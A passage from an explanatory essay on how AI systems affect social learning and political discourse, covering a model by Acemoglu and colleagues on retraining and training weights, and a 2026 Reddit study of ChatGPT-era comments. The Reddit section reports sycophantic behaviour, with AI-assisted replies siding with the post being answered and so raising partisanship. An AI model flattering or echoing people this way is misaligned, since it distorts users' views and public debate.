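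Now everyone gives a fifth of their weight to an AI that gets 90% of its training data from the majority. Each new answer from the AI is the average of its previous answer and what it has just learned. The two groups converge faster and are about 2,100 jobs apart after five rounds, compared with 5,000 without the AI. But they settle on about 53,600 jobs, which is further from the best estimate than where they would settle without the AI.

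A developer could fix this example by training on two thirds majority data and one third minority data. But developers don't know exactly who listens to whom, or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights improves learning across a broad set of possible societies, while slower updating makes reliable improvement possible. Rapid retraining keeps feeding the AI opinions it has already influenced, so it receives less and less independent information.

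They also consider several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local AIs improve learning in every society the model covers, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. On this account, a few dominant models are a risk even if they are neutral between the parties, because an error in one can spread to everyone.

The model doesn't help decide whether real populations will converge. The people in it agree in the long run with or without an AI, because everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly and no one judges evidence in a biased way. It also leaves out tailoring, since everyone gets the same AI output.

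### More partisan but politer replies

So far, the clearest signs of change in a whole community come from Reddit. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments posted on the site's largest political forum before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They scored each comment's slant by how often it used words and phrases typical of one party's speeches in Congress.

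After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile, with toxicity falling enough to move a typical comment to around the mildest 20%. People near the centre shifted slightly to the left, which may be a small example of a shared slant.

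The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to side with the post they were answering. This made them more partisan than the commenter's usual comments when the post came from someone in the same party, and milder when it came from the other party. The first effect was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more polarised.

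Sycophantic AIs usually agree with their user, but this one agrees with the person its user is replying to, whatever the user's own politics. The result therefore depends on who talks to whom. In a forum where most replies crossed party lines, this tendency could bring the two sides' comments closer together.

The timing fits an effect of ChatGPT. Partisanship rose mainly among people who had rarely posted before, and their comments also showed the strongest signs of AI assistance. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that make the 2022 midterm elections or a general trend on Reddit unlikely explanations. Hostility fell more widely, including in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, perhaps because politer replies encouraged others to be polite.

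But people's comments may not match their opinions. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a reply may post something more partisan than he believes because it sounded good. The scoring could also exaggerate the change. ChatGPT writes more formally than most Reddit users, and a formal comment may contain more of the phrases that politicians use in speeches, which would raise its partisan score even if its position were the same. Surveying commenters before and after they began using AI to write would show whether their views had changed along with their comments.
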